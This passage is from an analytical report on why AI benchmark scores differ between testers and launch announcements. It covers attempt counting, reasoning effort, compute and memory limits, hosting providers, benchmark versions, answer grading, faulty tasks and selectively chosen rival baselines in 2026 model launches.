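The strongest evidence for a model is a lead that holds both in a shared scaffold and when each model runs in the scaffold that suits it best. If the two comparisons disagree, the developer can still claim to have the better agent. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's report and 56.7% in the Center for AI Safety's plain Terminus-2 scaffold.

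## How attempts, effort and computing limits change the score

Two testers can give the same model the same scaffold and tasks and still publish scores more than 20 points apart. One may count the best of several attempts while the other counts a single attempt. One tester may also let the model compute for longer or give it a larger machine to work on.

### One system, six scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A system has a 90% chance of answering each of 20 easy questions correctly, a 50% chance on each of 40 medium ones, and a 5% chance on each of 40 hard ones. With one attempt per question, it answers 18 + 20 + 2 = 40 correctly on average, so its pass@1 is 40%, but other ways of counting attempts give different scores.

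| What the tester counts | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 40.0% |
| Best of two attempts (pass@2) | 53.7% |
| Best of five attempts (pass@5) | 67.8% |
| Vote among five, if wrong answers always agree | 39.9% |
| Vote among five, if wrong answers never agree | 56.3% |
| One of five, picked by a selector | 54.2% |

If each attempt at a medium question has a 50% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. For a hard question with a 5% chance per attempt, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

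In a vote, the system submits its most common answer. If every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, the correct answer needs at least three of the five votes. On a medium question that is an even chance, so voting gains nothing. If no two wrong attempts agree, two correct answers are enough to win, and the chance on a medium question rises to 84%. (This assumes that the system submits its first answer when all five differ.)

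A selector is a program, often another language model, that picks one of the attempts. In the table, at least one of the five attempts is correct in 67.8% of cases. The selector picks a correct attempt in 80% of those cases, which gives a score of 54.2%. A random pick would be correct in 59% of them, which brings the score back to 40%.

Testers can use pass@5 because they have the answer key. A user with five different answers still has to work out which one is right. A vote or a selector chooses one answer for the user, so its score describes a system a customer could buy, though at about five times the cost of one attempt. Voting also requires answers that a program can easily compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. None of these methods suits an agent that books flights, unless it can make its extra attempts somewhere they do no harm.

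### Meta's exceptions and its Contemplating mode

Meta's methodology for Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, uses one attempt per problem by default. Meta reports pass@5 on ZeroBench, as that benchmark's own leaderboard does, and pass@2 on ARC-AGI-2, following the rules of a public competition. Both choices are reasonable and disclosed, and they don't distort comparisons as long as rivals' scores follow the same rule. Meta's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score is still a pass@1 score, although it averages 15 attempts per task.

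Muse Spark also has a "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents generate solutions in parallel, refine them over several rounds and combine them into one answer. Meta scores only the final answer. Strictly speaking, this is a scaffold, but Meta offers it as a mode of the same model.

*Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, for a separate mode of the model. *Life After Llama* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the ordinary Thinking mode. The 18-point gap probably overstates what the separate mode adds, because the scores come from different testers and AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists the higher one as a score with tools. In Meta's tests of its own model, those tools are a command line and a web browser. A fair comparison would give the ordinary mode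 the same tools.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a closer comparison, with one tester and no external tools. On seven tests of knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Contemplating mode beat the ordinary model on six, by 1.3 to 6.4 points, and scored 2.4 points lower on the seventh. The average gain was 2.3 points. Several of these scores were already near 90%, which left little room for improvement, so the mode may well help more on harder questions.

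Meta writes that using several agents improves results "with comparable latency", meaning that the user waits about as long, but acknowledges that this mode needs substantially more computing. Response time therefore doesn't show how much computing went into an answer.

### Reasoning effort and limits on steps and time

Meta ran all the models it compared at their highest reasoning effort, which was "high" for Gemini, "xhigh" for GPT and "max" for Claude. That gives each model its best chance of a high score but doesn't equalize the computing used, because the settings aren't measured in a common unit. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its settings allow.

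More reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues tested two Claude models with no reasoning and with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. In most of their comparisons, the higher setting had lower accuracy. Those were 2025 models with a small reasoning budget, so the finding may not apply to current ones, but it is a good reason not to assume that a rival would have scored higher with more effort.

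For agents, the tester also has to choose when to stop a run. The 2024 OSWorld experiments allowed 15 steps. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports limits of 200 steps on OSWorld-Verified and 500 on the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks. These limits are hard to compare across developers because Meta's model may combine several clicks and keystrokes in one step. An agent that can do only one action per step would need a higher limit to do the same work.

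A time limit can matter in the same way. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the organizers removed the score because OpenBlock Labs had set a 30-minute limit for every task, when most had a limit of 5 minutes. The change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on 3. OB-1 returned to first place when the company reran the test with the correct limits, but the first submission alone could not have established that lead.

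### A lead at unequal cost

In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard had 17 entries, with the reasoning effort and cost of each. The table shows six of them.

| Rank | Effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xhigh | 83.8% | $553 |
| 2 | xhigh | 83.1% | $2,059 |
| 3 | high | 80.4% | $439 |
| 4 | high | 79.3% | $134 |
| 12 | max | 68.9% | $600 |
| 17 | max | 58.7% | $277 |

For 14 of the 17 entries, another entry scored higher and cost less. The other three, ranked first, third and fourth, offer the best available score at each price. Among these, spending $439 instead of $134 raises the score by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error, and spending $553 adds another 3.4 points. The second-ranked entry cost almost four times as much as the first and scored slightly lower.

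This leaderboard lists one score as 76.2% ± 1.2%, while Harbor, the platform that hosts the benchmark, lists it as 76.2% ± 2.4%. The smaller margin is apparently one standard error and the larger a 95% margin. Neither seems to include task-sampling error, which would raise the standard error to at least 2.0 points with five attempts at each of 89 tasks.

The first-ranked entry beat the fourth by 4.5 points and cost about four times as much. This supports the claim that it scores higher when each developer decides how much to spend, but not that it scores higher for the same money. With the same $553, the developer of the fourth entry could have made four times as many attempts and added a selector, or perhaps raised the reasoning effort. That might have closed the gap, or it might have added very little if the selector was poor, and only a test at equal cost would show which.

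A reader who wants to know whether any AI system can do a job at all needs the highest score, whatever it cost, but a company that will run the agent thousands of times a day needs the score at a price it can afford. Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

Equal cost also needs a definition. Giving two models the same number of tokens doesn't make their costs equal, because token prices vary widely. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The price per token alone doesn't determine the cost of a task either, because models use different numbers of tokens. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Kapoor and colleagues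 therefore plot accuracy against both dollars and tokens.

### Memory and processors

An agent that compiles programs or trains small models needs memory and processor time, and the tester decides how much it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company began studying this after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the containers, the isolated environments where the agents work, and most of these faults were unrelated to the model's ability.

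Container software has separate settings for the amount of a resource, such as memory, that it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specifies for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a system that tolerated such spikes.

The engineers then ran the benchmark at six levels of resources, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Between strict enforcement and three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score didn't change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the resources and no cap, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points, because the extra resources let the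 agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. The total gain from strict enforcement to no cap was 6 points (p < 0.01).

For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of Python data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. The memory limit can therefore change which model scores higher, as well as how high each one scores.

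Anthropic treats up to three times the specified resources as safe, which may be slightly generous. If almost 4 points of the 6-point gain came above that level, about 2 came below it. A 2-point difference that fails a significance test could still be real, and it is larger than many gaps between adjacent leaderboard entries.

The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's other models showed an effect in the same direction, but the company didn't test other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they didn't measure this. They advise scepticism about any lead below 3 points on an agentic benchmark until the testers have documented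 and matched their setups.

The Terminal-Bench organizers used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and leading models rarely, if ever, run out of time.

### Six cores and 8 GB

In July 2026, GodelNumbering, a Hacker News user and self-described former Meta employee, accused Meta of breaking the rules of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Meta had tested Muse Spark 1.1 with 6 processor cores and 8 GB of memory per task. GodelNumbering said that no task in the benchmark allows 6 cores and only 8 of the 89 allow 8 GB, and that this "disqualifies the results".

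Meta's report confirms the limits, and Meta had already disclosed the same ones in April for version 2.0. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five attempts per task and forbids custom time limits or resources. Meta made five attempts but changed the resources, so its run would not have qualified. GodelNumbering is right that the score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard, but "disqualified" is too strong, because the rules apply to leaderboard entries and Meta published this score in its own report.

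It is less clear how much the extra resources helped. Another user replied that Anthropic had found no significant change in scores at up to three times the specified resources. But GodelNumbering's examples include training an image-recognition network and writing a processor emulator, both specified at one core and 2 GB of memory. Meta's agent had six times the cores and four times the memory on those tasks, which is beyond the range where Anthropic's scores held steady. A network also trains faster on six cores than on one, and in GodelNumbering's experience the most common failure is running out of time.

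Extra resources should now have a smaller effect than the 6 points Anthropic found on version 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026), the announcement of version 2.1, reports fixes to eight tasks whose resources had been too small for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.

Measuring how the limits affect Muse Spark 1.1's score would require running the model in the same scaffold under both sets of limits, and Meta's report covers only one set. The leaderboard seems to have a score for the model that follows the benchmark's rules and so can be compared with other entries. That score is 76.2% at xhigh effort, dated July 9, the day of Meta's report. The entry is almost certainly Muse Spark 1.1, because the developer site Tenten reports that Meta listed the same score for that model, in the mini-swe-agent scaffold, in a chart for its successor.

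### The same open model from different providers

Anyone may host an open model, and outside testers often rent access from one of many providers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else the same. It averaged four runs, retried failed requests up to three times, and counted requests that still failed as wrong answers. Every model's score varied with the provider, though by different amounts.

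Much of this came from how providers ran the model rather than from what the model knew. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached Epoch AI's length limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer some of the questions properly, and several providers didn't allow that many. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, which then scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

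If a share e of requests fails regardless of difficulty and the tester counts these failures as wrong answers, a true score of s becomes s(1 − e). With 5% of requests failing, a model that would have scored 78% gets 74.1%. Failed requests affect agents more because agents send many requests per task. If each request has a 0.5% chance of failing and one failure ends the attempt, an agent that sends 50 requests per attempt will lose 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of its attempts. Retries reduce this loss, and Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before publishing its own results.

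The way a tester's software communicates with a model can also affect the model's score. Many providers accept requests in a standard format that OpenAI introduced, but this format doesn't always support everything a model can do. The developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one. Kapoor and colleagues add that services that pass requests on to several providers may use one name for versions of a model that differ in numerical precision.

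Faults in how a model is served mostly lower the scores that outsiders measure, since a developer testing its own model can fix its own servers. An outside score below the developer's is therefore weak evidence that the developer exaggerated, especially soon after a release. Epoch AI found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Testers could use the developer's own service as a reference, but they may not want to send it a private benchmark's questions. They often have to try other providers until they reproduce a known score, which is one of the main reasons independent tests of open models take so long.

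## When one benchmark name covers several tests

Meta and Google both report scores on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, but they run different tests. In April 2026, Meta used only the standard set, where the question is given as text beside the image and has up to ten answer options. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash averages the scores on the standard set and the vision set, where the question is part of the image.

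### The three sets of MMMU-Pro

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built MMMU-Pro from an older benchmark called MMMU. They gave the MMMU questions, without images, to four language models ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of the models usually got right. From the rest they drew 1,800 questions and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. Experts then removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730. For the vision set, annotators displayed each question on a screen with varying fonts and backgrounds, and took a photo or screenshot. The model being tested receives only that picture.

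The official score is the average of the ten-option set and the vision set. Yue and colleagues also tested models with the original options, usually four, but only for comparison. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Four options | Ten options | Vision | Official average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% |
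| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 31.0% |

Reporting the ten-option set alone would have raised GPT-4o's score by about 2 points and LLaVA-OneVision's by 7. It would also have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o, which leads on the official average. The gap between those two models is well within sampling error on both the ten-option set and the official average, but a developer could have chosen the set that favoured its own model.

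Misreading the text explains little of the drop in scores on the vision set. GPT-4o's transcriptions of the pictured questions were 92.3% similar to the originals, and asking it to transcribe each question before answering raised its score by only 0.3 points. Yue and colleagues examined 60 of its errors on this set and classified 46% as reasoning errors.

Leading models probably lose less today when the question is inside the picture. On the questions in the Vietnamese benchmark *VMMU* (2025) that require the image, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.6% when the question was inside the picture and 87.4% when it came as separate text. The same 1.8-point gap between the two MMMU-Pro sets would move their average by 0.9 points, so Meta's choice probably adds one or two points to a strong model's score.

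The number of options matters more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard that uses the four-option questions. OpenAI reported 83% without tools, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 84.6% with tools. For Gemini 3 Pro, Vals AI measured 87.5% and Google reported 81.0%.

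Part of this difference is luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing correctly:

score = k + (1 − k)g

Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten (some questions have fewer than ten). GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, which is the expected score if it answered 53% of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest at random. The same assumption predicts 59.0% with ten options. It scored 54.0%, so fewer lucky guesses account for about half of its 10.7-point drop. The rest probably comes from wrong options that resemble the right one, since Yue and colleagues found that models often picked the closest-looking answer.

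The human score used for comparison also differs between versions. Vals AI writes that leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, whom it puts at 88.6%. That figure is the estimate for questions with four answer options, while the estimate for the official sets is 85.4%. Both are extrapolated from experts' answers to the older MMMU, because Yue and colleagues did not test people on the new benchmark.

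In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the Vals AI leaderboard with 90.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* with 89%. A reader can't rank the two models from these scores without knowing that both testers used the same test set.

### Finding a button on a large screen

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can locate a button, icon or menu item in a screenshot of professional software. The model receives an instruction such as "delete file or folder" and returns a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target's box. The benchmark has 1,581 of these instructions from 23 applications, and the average target covers 0.07% of the screen.

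On a 4K screen (3,840 pixels wide), a square target of that size is about 76 pixels on each side. If the tester shrinks the screenshot to a width of 1,344 pixels, the target shrinks to 27 pixels. Meta resized large images to fit the limits of each model's interface, so the models may have received the same button at different sizes. Some researchers publish their limits. For example, *PEAR* (2026) kept every image between about 1.0 and 12.8 million pixels, and the upper limit is enough for a full 4K screenshot.

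Cropping helps because it shows the model a small area in more detail. Li and colleagues asked two models for a first guess, cropped the image to the area around it, and asked again. They varied only the size of the crop.

| Crop, in pixels | OS-Atlas-7B | UGround-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| 512 × 512 | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| 768 × 768 | 34.2% | 28.8% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 40.2% | 28.2% |
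| 1,280 × 1,280 | 40.1% | 26.3% |

OS-Atlas-7B more than doubled its score without any further training. UGround-7B scored 2 points higher than OS-Atlas-7B with the smallest crop but 12 points lower with a 1,024-pixel crop. OS-Atlas-7B reached 48.1% when GPT-4o proposed where to look, although GPT-4o scored only 0.8% when it located the targets itself.

These are small models from 2024, and the gains are probably smaller for models that can handle larger images. Meta still writes that tools "frequently bring gains" on this benchmark, and reports a separate score with them. It gave its own model and Gemini a cropping tool and GPT a Python interpreter, aiming to use the tool that helped each model most. That is fairer than giving them all the same tool, but it depends on Meta having found the best tool for its rivals.

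The format of the answer can matter more than the crop. Meta asked for normalized coordinates, which express a position as a fraction of the screen's width and height. Google's documentation puts Gemini's vertical coordinate first, so Meta used the order (y, x) for that model. If read in the usual (x, y) order, a correct answer 80% across and 10% down would become a point 10% across and 80% down.

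A perfect model would then score close to zero. Suppose every target spans the same fraction of the screen's width as of its height. For a target covering 0.07% of the screen, that fraction is √0.0007, or 2.6%. The swapped point hits the target only if the two coordinates of the target's centre differ by less than half of that, or 1.3%. If targets were spread evenly over the screen, this would happen about 3% of the time.

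Meta suspected a similar mismatch with Grok 4.2, which did not seem to use normalized coordinates by default, and left its result out. Omitting it was reasonable, because a near-zero score would not have measured the model's visual ability. But the comparison therefore provides no evidence that Meta's model is better than Grok at this task.

Testers of complete computer-use agents also have to choose a screen resolution. Li and colleagues found that all four models they examined became less accurate as targets took up less of the image, so an agent tested at a higher resolution may face a harder task even if the instructions are identical. Google ran OSWorld-Verified at the default 1080p and allowed up to 100 steps per task, half the limit Meta later gave Muse Spark 1.1.

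### From a written answer to a verdict

The rule that finds the answer in a model's response has the largest measured effect on the score. In *Learning to Look* (2026), a model scored 8.9% on MMMU under the default rule of a widely used testing program. That rule often couldn't find the chosen option in a long response and marked the response wrong. Rescoring the same responses with rules that looked first for an explicit answer phrase and then for a bold letter raised the score to 55.1%.

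A score below random guessing is a useful warning sign. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Qwen 3.5 Plus has 22.8%, which is below chance, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash has 81.9%. The most likely explanation is a fault in the test, such as responses that were too long or answers that the extraction rule couldn't parse. A smaller fault would be much harder to notice, because a model that loses 5 points this way still has a plausible score.

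Testers can use a second model to read the responses. In *PEAR*, GPT-4o judged only the responses that the parsing rules couldn't handle. This second pass can only raise a score, and it helps most with models that often don't follow the requested format, so a fair comparison has to apply it to every model. Meta used fixed rules to grade MMMU-Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to grade answers to questions about charts. For SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about images, Meta used GPT-4o because the benchmark's official software uses it.

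Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can change a score considerably. If a model's true score is s, and the grader accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

measured score = sa + (1 − s)b

If a system answers 60% of the questions correctly, a strict grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones would give it a score of 57.4%. A lenient grader that accepts all the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones would give it 62%. These error rates are invented, but they show that two fairly accurate graders can differ by almost 5 points on the same answers.

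### Questions that don't need the image

A multimodal score may also include questions that a model can answer without the image. Testers check for this with a text-only control, in which they rerun the benchmark without the image but with the same prompt and scoring. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, also does the reverse, keeping the image and removing the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a run with only the answer options, which shows whether their wording reveals the correct answer.

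The 2024 study that introduced the benchmark MMStar showed that models could answer many multimodal questions without the images, as Yuan, Ruan and colleagues recount in *MMGist* (2026). Sometimes the wording leaves only one plausible option, and sometimes the model has learned the relevant fact in training. Yue and colleagues give an example from the original MMMU, a question about which group most strongly supported the Grange, a figure in a cartoon. Without the cartoon, Llama 3 identified the Grange as an American farmers' organization and chose "Western farmers".

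Models can still answer many questions in the older benchmarks without seeing the images. Yuan and colleagues gave five recent models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU, where random guessing scores about 22%, and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. The researchers removed yes-or-no questions that the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time and other questions that they answered correctly more than half the time, which eliminated 40.7% of the total.

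Newer benchmarks depend more, but not entirely, on their images. On the Korean benchmark *KMMMU* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without images, and GPT-5 Mini fell from 21.3% to 9.8%. The researchers take this as support for the benchmark, but both models kept almost half of their scores. On *MM-CoT* (2025), removing the images reduced accuracy by 30% to 60%.

This matters when a developer attributes a lead to better vision. Suppose system A scores 75% with images and 55% without, while system B scores 73% and 48%. A leads by 2 points with images, but the images add 20 points to A's score and 25 to B's. A's lead could easily come from knowing more or guessing better. The gains are an imperfect measure of vision, since A had less room to improve, but they are enough to cast doubt on the developer's explanation.

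The problem is less serious for an overall ranking. Yuan and colleagues then removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model answered correctly, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but 21 of the models moved by no more than one place and the top three stayed in the same order. Part of the fall came from removing easy questions, so it doesn't measure how much questions that didn't require images had inflated the scores. GPT-5 dropped from fifth to eighth place, enough to change what its developer could claim.

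### Versions, subsets and repairs

A score on "OSWorld" may come from the original benchmark, OSWorld-Verified or OSWorld 2.0, and Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the last two differ by more than 60 points. ScreenSpot also has three versions. According to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025), ScreenSpot-v2 has the same number of instructions as the original, 1,272, but corrects errors in the labels. ScreenSpot-Pro is a different test with much smaller targets, which take up an average of 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in the original, where the images are cropped parts of a screen.

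A new version of a benchmark can keep the same tasks and change how they are scored. Artificial Analysis lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 4.1 separately because version 4.1 scores the same 66 tasks with updated checks. If a developer compares its system's 4.1 score with a rival's 4.0 score, the scores could differ even where the two systems did equally well.

Developers may also test on different parts of the same version. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, Meta reports scores on the 120 public tasks, while Google takes its scores from the organizers' leaderboard, which uses a semi-private set. Readers can't tell from the name alone which set a score refers to, and the public tasks are more likely to have appeared in training data.

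Leaving out a few tasks has a limited effect on a score, and a reader can calculate the limits. On the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI used for o3 and o4-mini, a model that solved 334 would score 70.0%. Its score on all 500 tasks would be 66.8% (334/500) if it failed the 23 missing tasks and 71.4% (357/500) if it solved them. The true value is probably near 70%, unless the tasks that wouldn't run were unusually hard or easy. Still, the 4.6-point range is wider than many announced leads.

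Repairing a benchmark's tests can also raise a score. Meta changed the tests for five SWE-bench Verified tasks. For three tasks, the original tests rejected the official solution, and Meta followed Google's earlier practice in fixing them. The other two tasks failed on Meta's machines because of an internet access problem. All five repairs make the score more accurate, and Meta names every task. But a rival model tested on the original version could not have passed the first three, which gives Meta an advantage of up to 0.6 points. The other two repairs only restored tasks that should already work on most other systems.

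### Faulty tasks and the highest possible score

If a share f of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution, an honest system can score at most 1 − f. In 2024, OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, to remove such faults and produce SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

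- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description didn't mention. One test looks for a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 26, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single error in a mathematics library, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 7 had other problems.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418/500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so less than 3 points would have been left to gain. The audit didn't cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which may have tests that accept bad solutions.

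Yet Vals AI later measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. If that run used all 500 tasks and the original tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI called those tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but many were evidently possible. A model can guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. It may also have learned the original fix in training, because the projects are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible and all the leading models it examined could recall details of some tasks or their solutions.

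Small leads near the top then depend on guessing and memorization rather than programming skill. Imagine two agents that solve all 418 sound tasks and have a 20% chance of guessing what the tests require on each of the other 82. Each will pass about 16 of the faulty tasks, with a standard deviation of √(82 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 3.6. The difference between the agents has a standard deviation of 5.1 tasks, or 1 percentage point, even though they program equally well. If one of them has also memorized 31 of the fixes, its score rises by up to 6.2 points.

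The same thing happens with questions about images, because removing the easy ones leaves a larger share of faulty ones. Yuan and colleagues removed the questions that needed no image and those that almost every model solved, which left 8,831. Reviewers found faults in 1,569 of these (17.8%), including wrong official answers, ambiguous wording and scoring rules that reject correct responses.

The technology news site The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified, since leaked answers can make rivals look better than they are. That is possible, but anyone can check the examples of faulty tests by comparing the public tests with the task descriptions. The overall count is harder to check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate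 old scores using only the sound tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 faulty tasks, and human engineers identified 249. By July 2026, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

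That score would be impossible if every faulty task rejected correct work, but some have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. The agents put these at 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers at 9.4%. Excluding these, the agents counted about 170 tasks that are too strict, too vague or misleading. A system that failed all of them could score at most 76.7%, so the leading model must have passed at least 26. Without the verdicts on individual tasks, outsiders can't tell how many it passed by sensible guessing and how many by remembering the answer.

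## How the choice of rivals' scores produces a lead

A lead is the difference between a new system's score and a rival's score, called the baseline. The developer who announces the lead chooses both scores. A rival often has several scores on the same benchmark, and choosing a lower one as the baseline widens the lead without any change to the new system.

A launch table, the grid of scores in an announcement, usually compares fresh runs of the new system with rivals' scores. The developer can copy those scores from the rival's maker, copy them from a public leaderboard, or test the rival itself. Google did all three for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. It used rivals' self-reported scores by default, took Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores from the public leaderboard, and ran its own test of GPT-5.5 on a set of questions about charts. On SWE-bench Pro, it ran Gemini five times in an internal version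 of its own scaffold, Antigravity, and compared the average with rivals' self-reported scores.

### Four launches in one week

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) presents Meta's release as an attempt to keep pace with the other three.

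All four models have a score on DeepSWE, Datacurve's programming benchmark. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the launch figures: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On these numbers alone, Meta has the best programming agent and Anthropic is far behind.

Marie objects that the four scores don't come from one experiment. Google and Meta took their rivals' scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, every model on that leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent and goes through all the tasks four times. Meta ran its own model, and Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that the result was still missing from the leaderboard on September 4. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 matches the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

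The next table shows the DeepSWE scores in three of the announcements. The scores come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and, for Google's announcement, a summary by the software company Vellum.

| Model | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 75.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
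| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | – | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 67.4% |

Meta's and OpenAI's models each lead in their own company's table, and neither table includes the other company's new model. Gemini 3.8 Flash is just behind Claude Opus 5 in Google's table and just ahead of it in OpenAI's. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* states that the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on this benchmark. That claim depends on a 1-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

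### Whether the top three differ

On DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks, Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks. At a score of 75%, one run of 113 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/113), or 4.1 points. A claim about programming in general would therefore have a margin of error of about 8 points after one run, and four runs would reduce it only to about 7.

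For a claim about these 113 tasks alone, only luck between attempts matters. Suppose that it accounts for 40% of the variance, as in the earlier worked example. The average variance within a task is then 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.075, and after four runs each score has a standard error of

√(0.075/(4 × 113)) = 1.3 points

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 1.3, or 1.8 points, so the gap between first and third place is less than one standard error. With half the variance, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the gap still wouldn't be statistically significant. The scores therefore can't distinguish the top three systems, even if all three took exactly the same test.

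Fable 5.1 scores more than 6 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap too large to be chance on the same tasks if Anthropic also made four runs. A different setup could explain it. OpenAI's table lists the older Claude Fable 5 at 69.9%, higher than its successor, so the two Fable models may not have been run under the same conditions.

### One model, several scores

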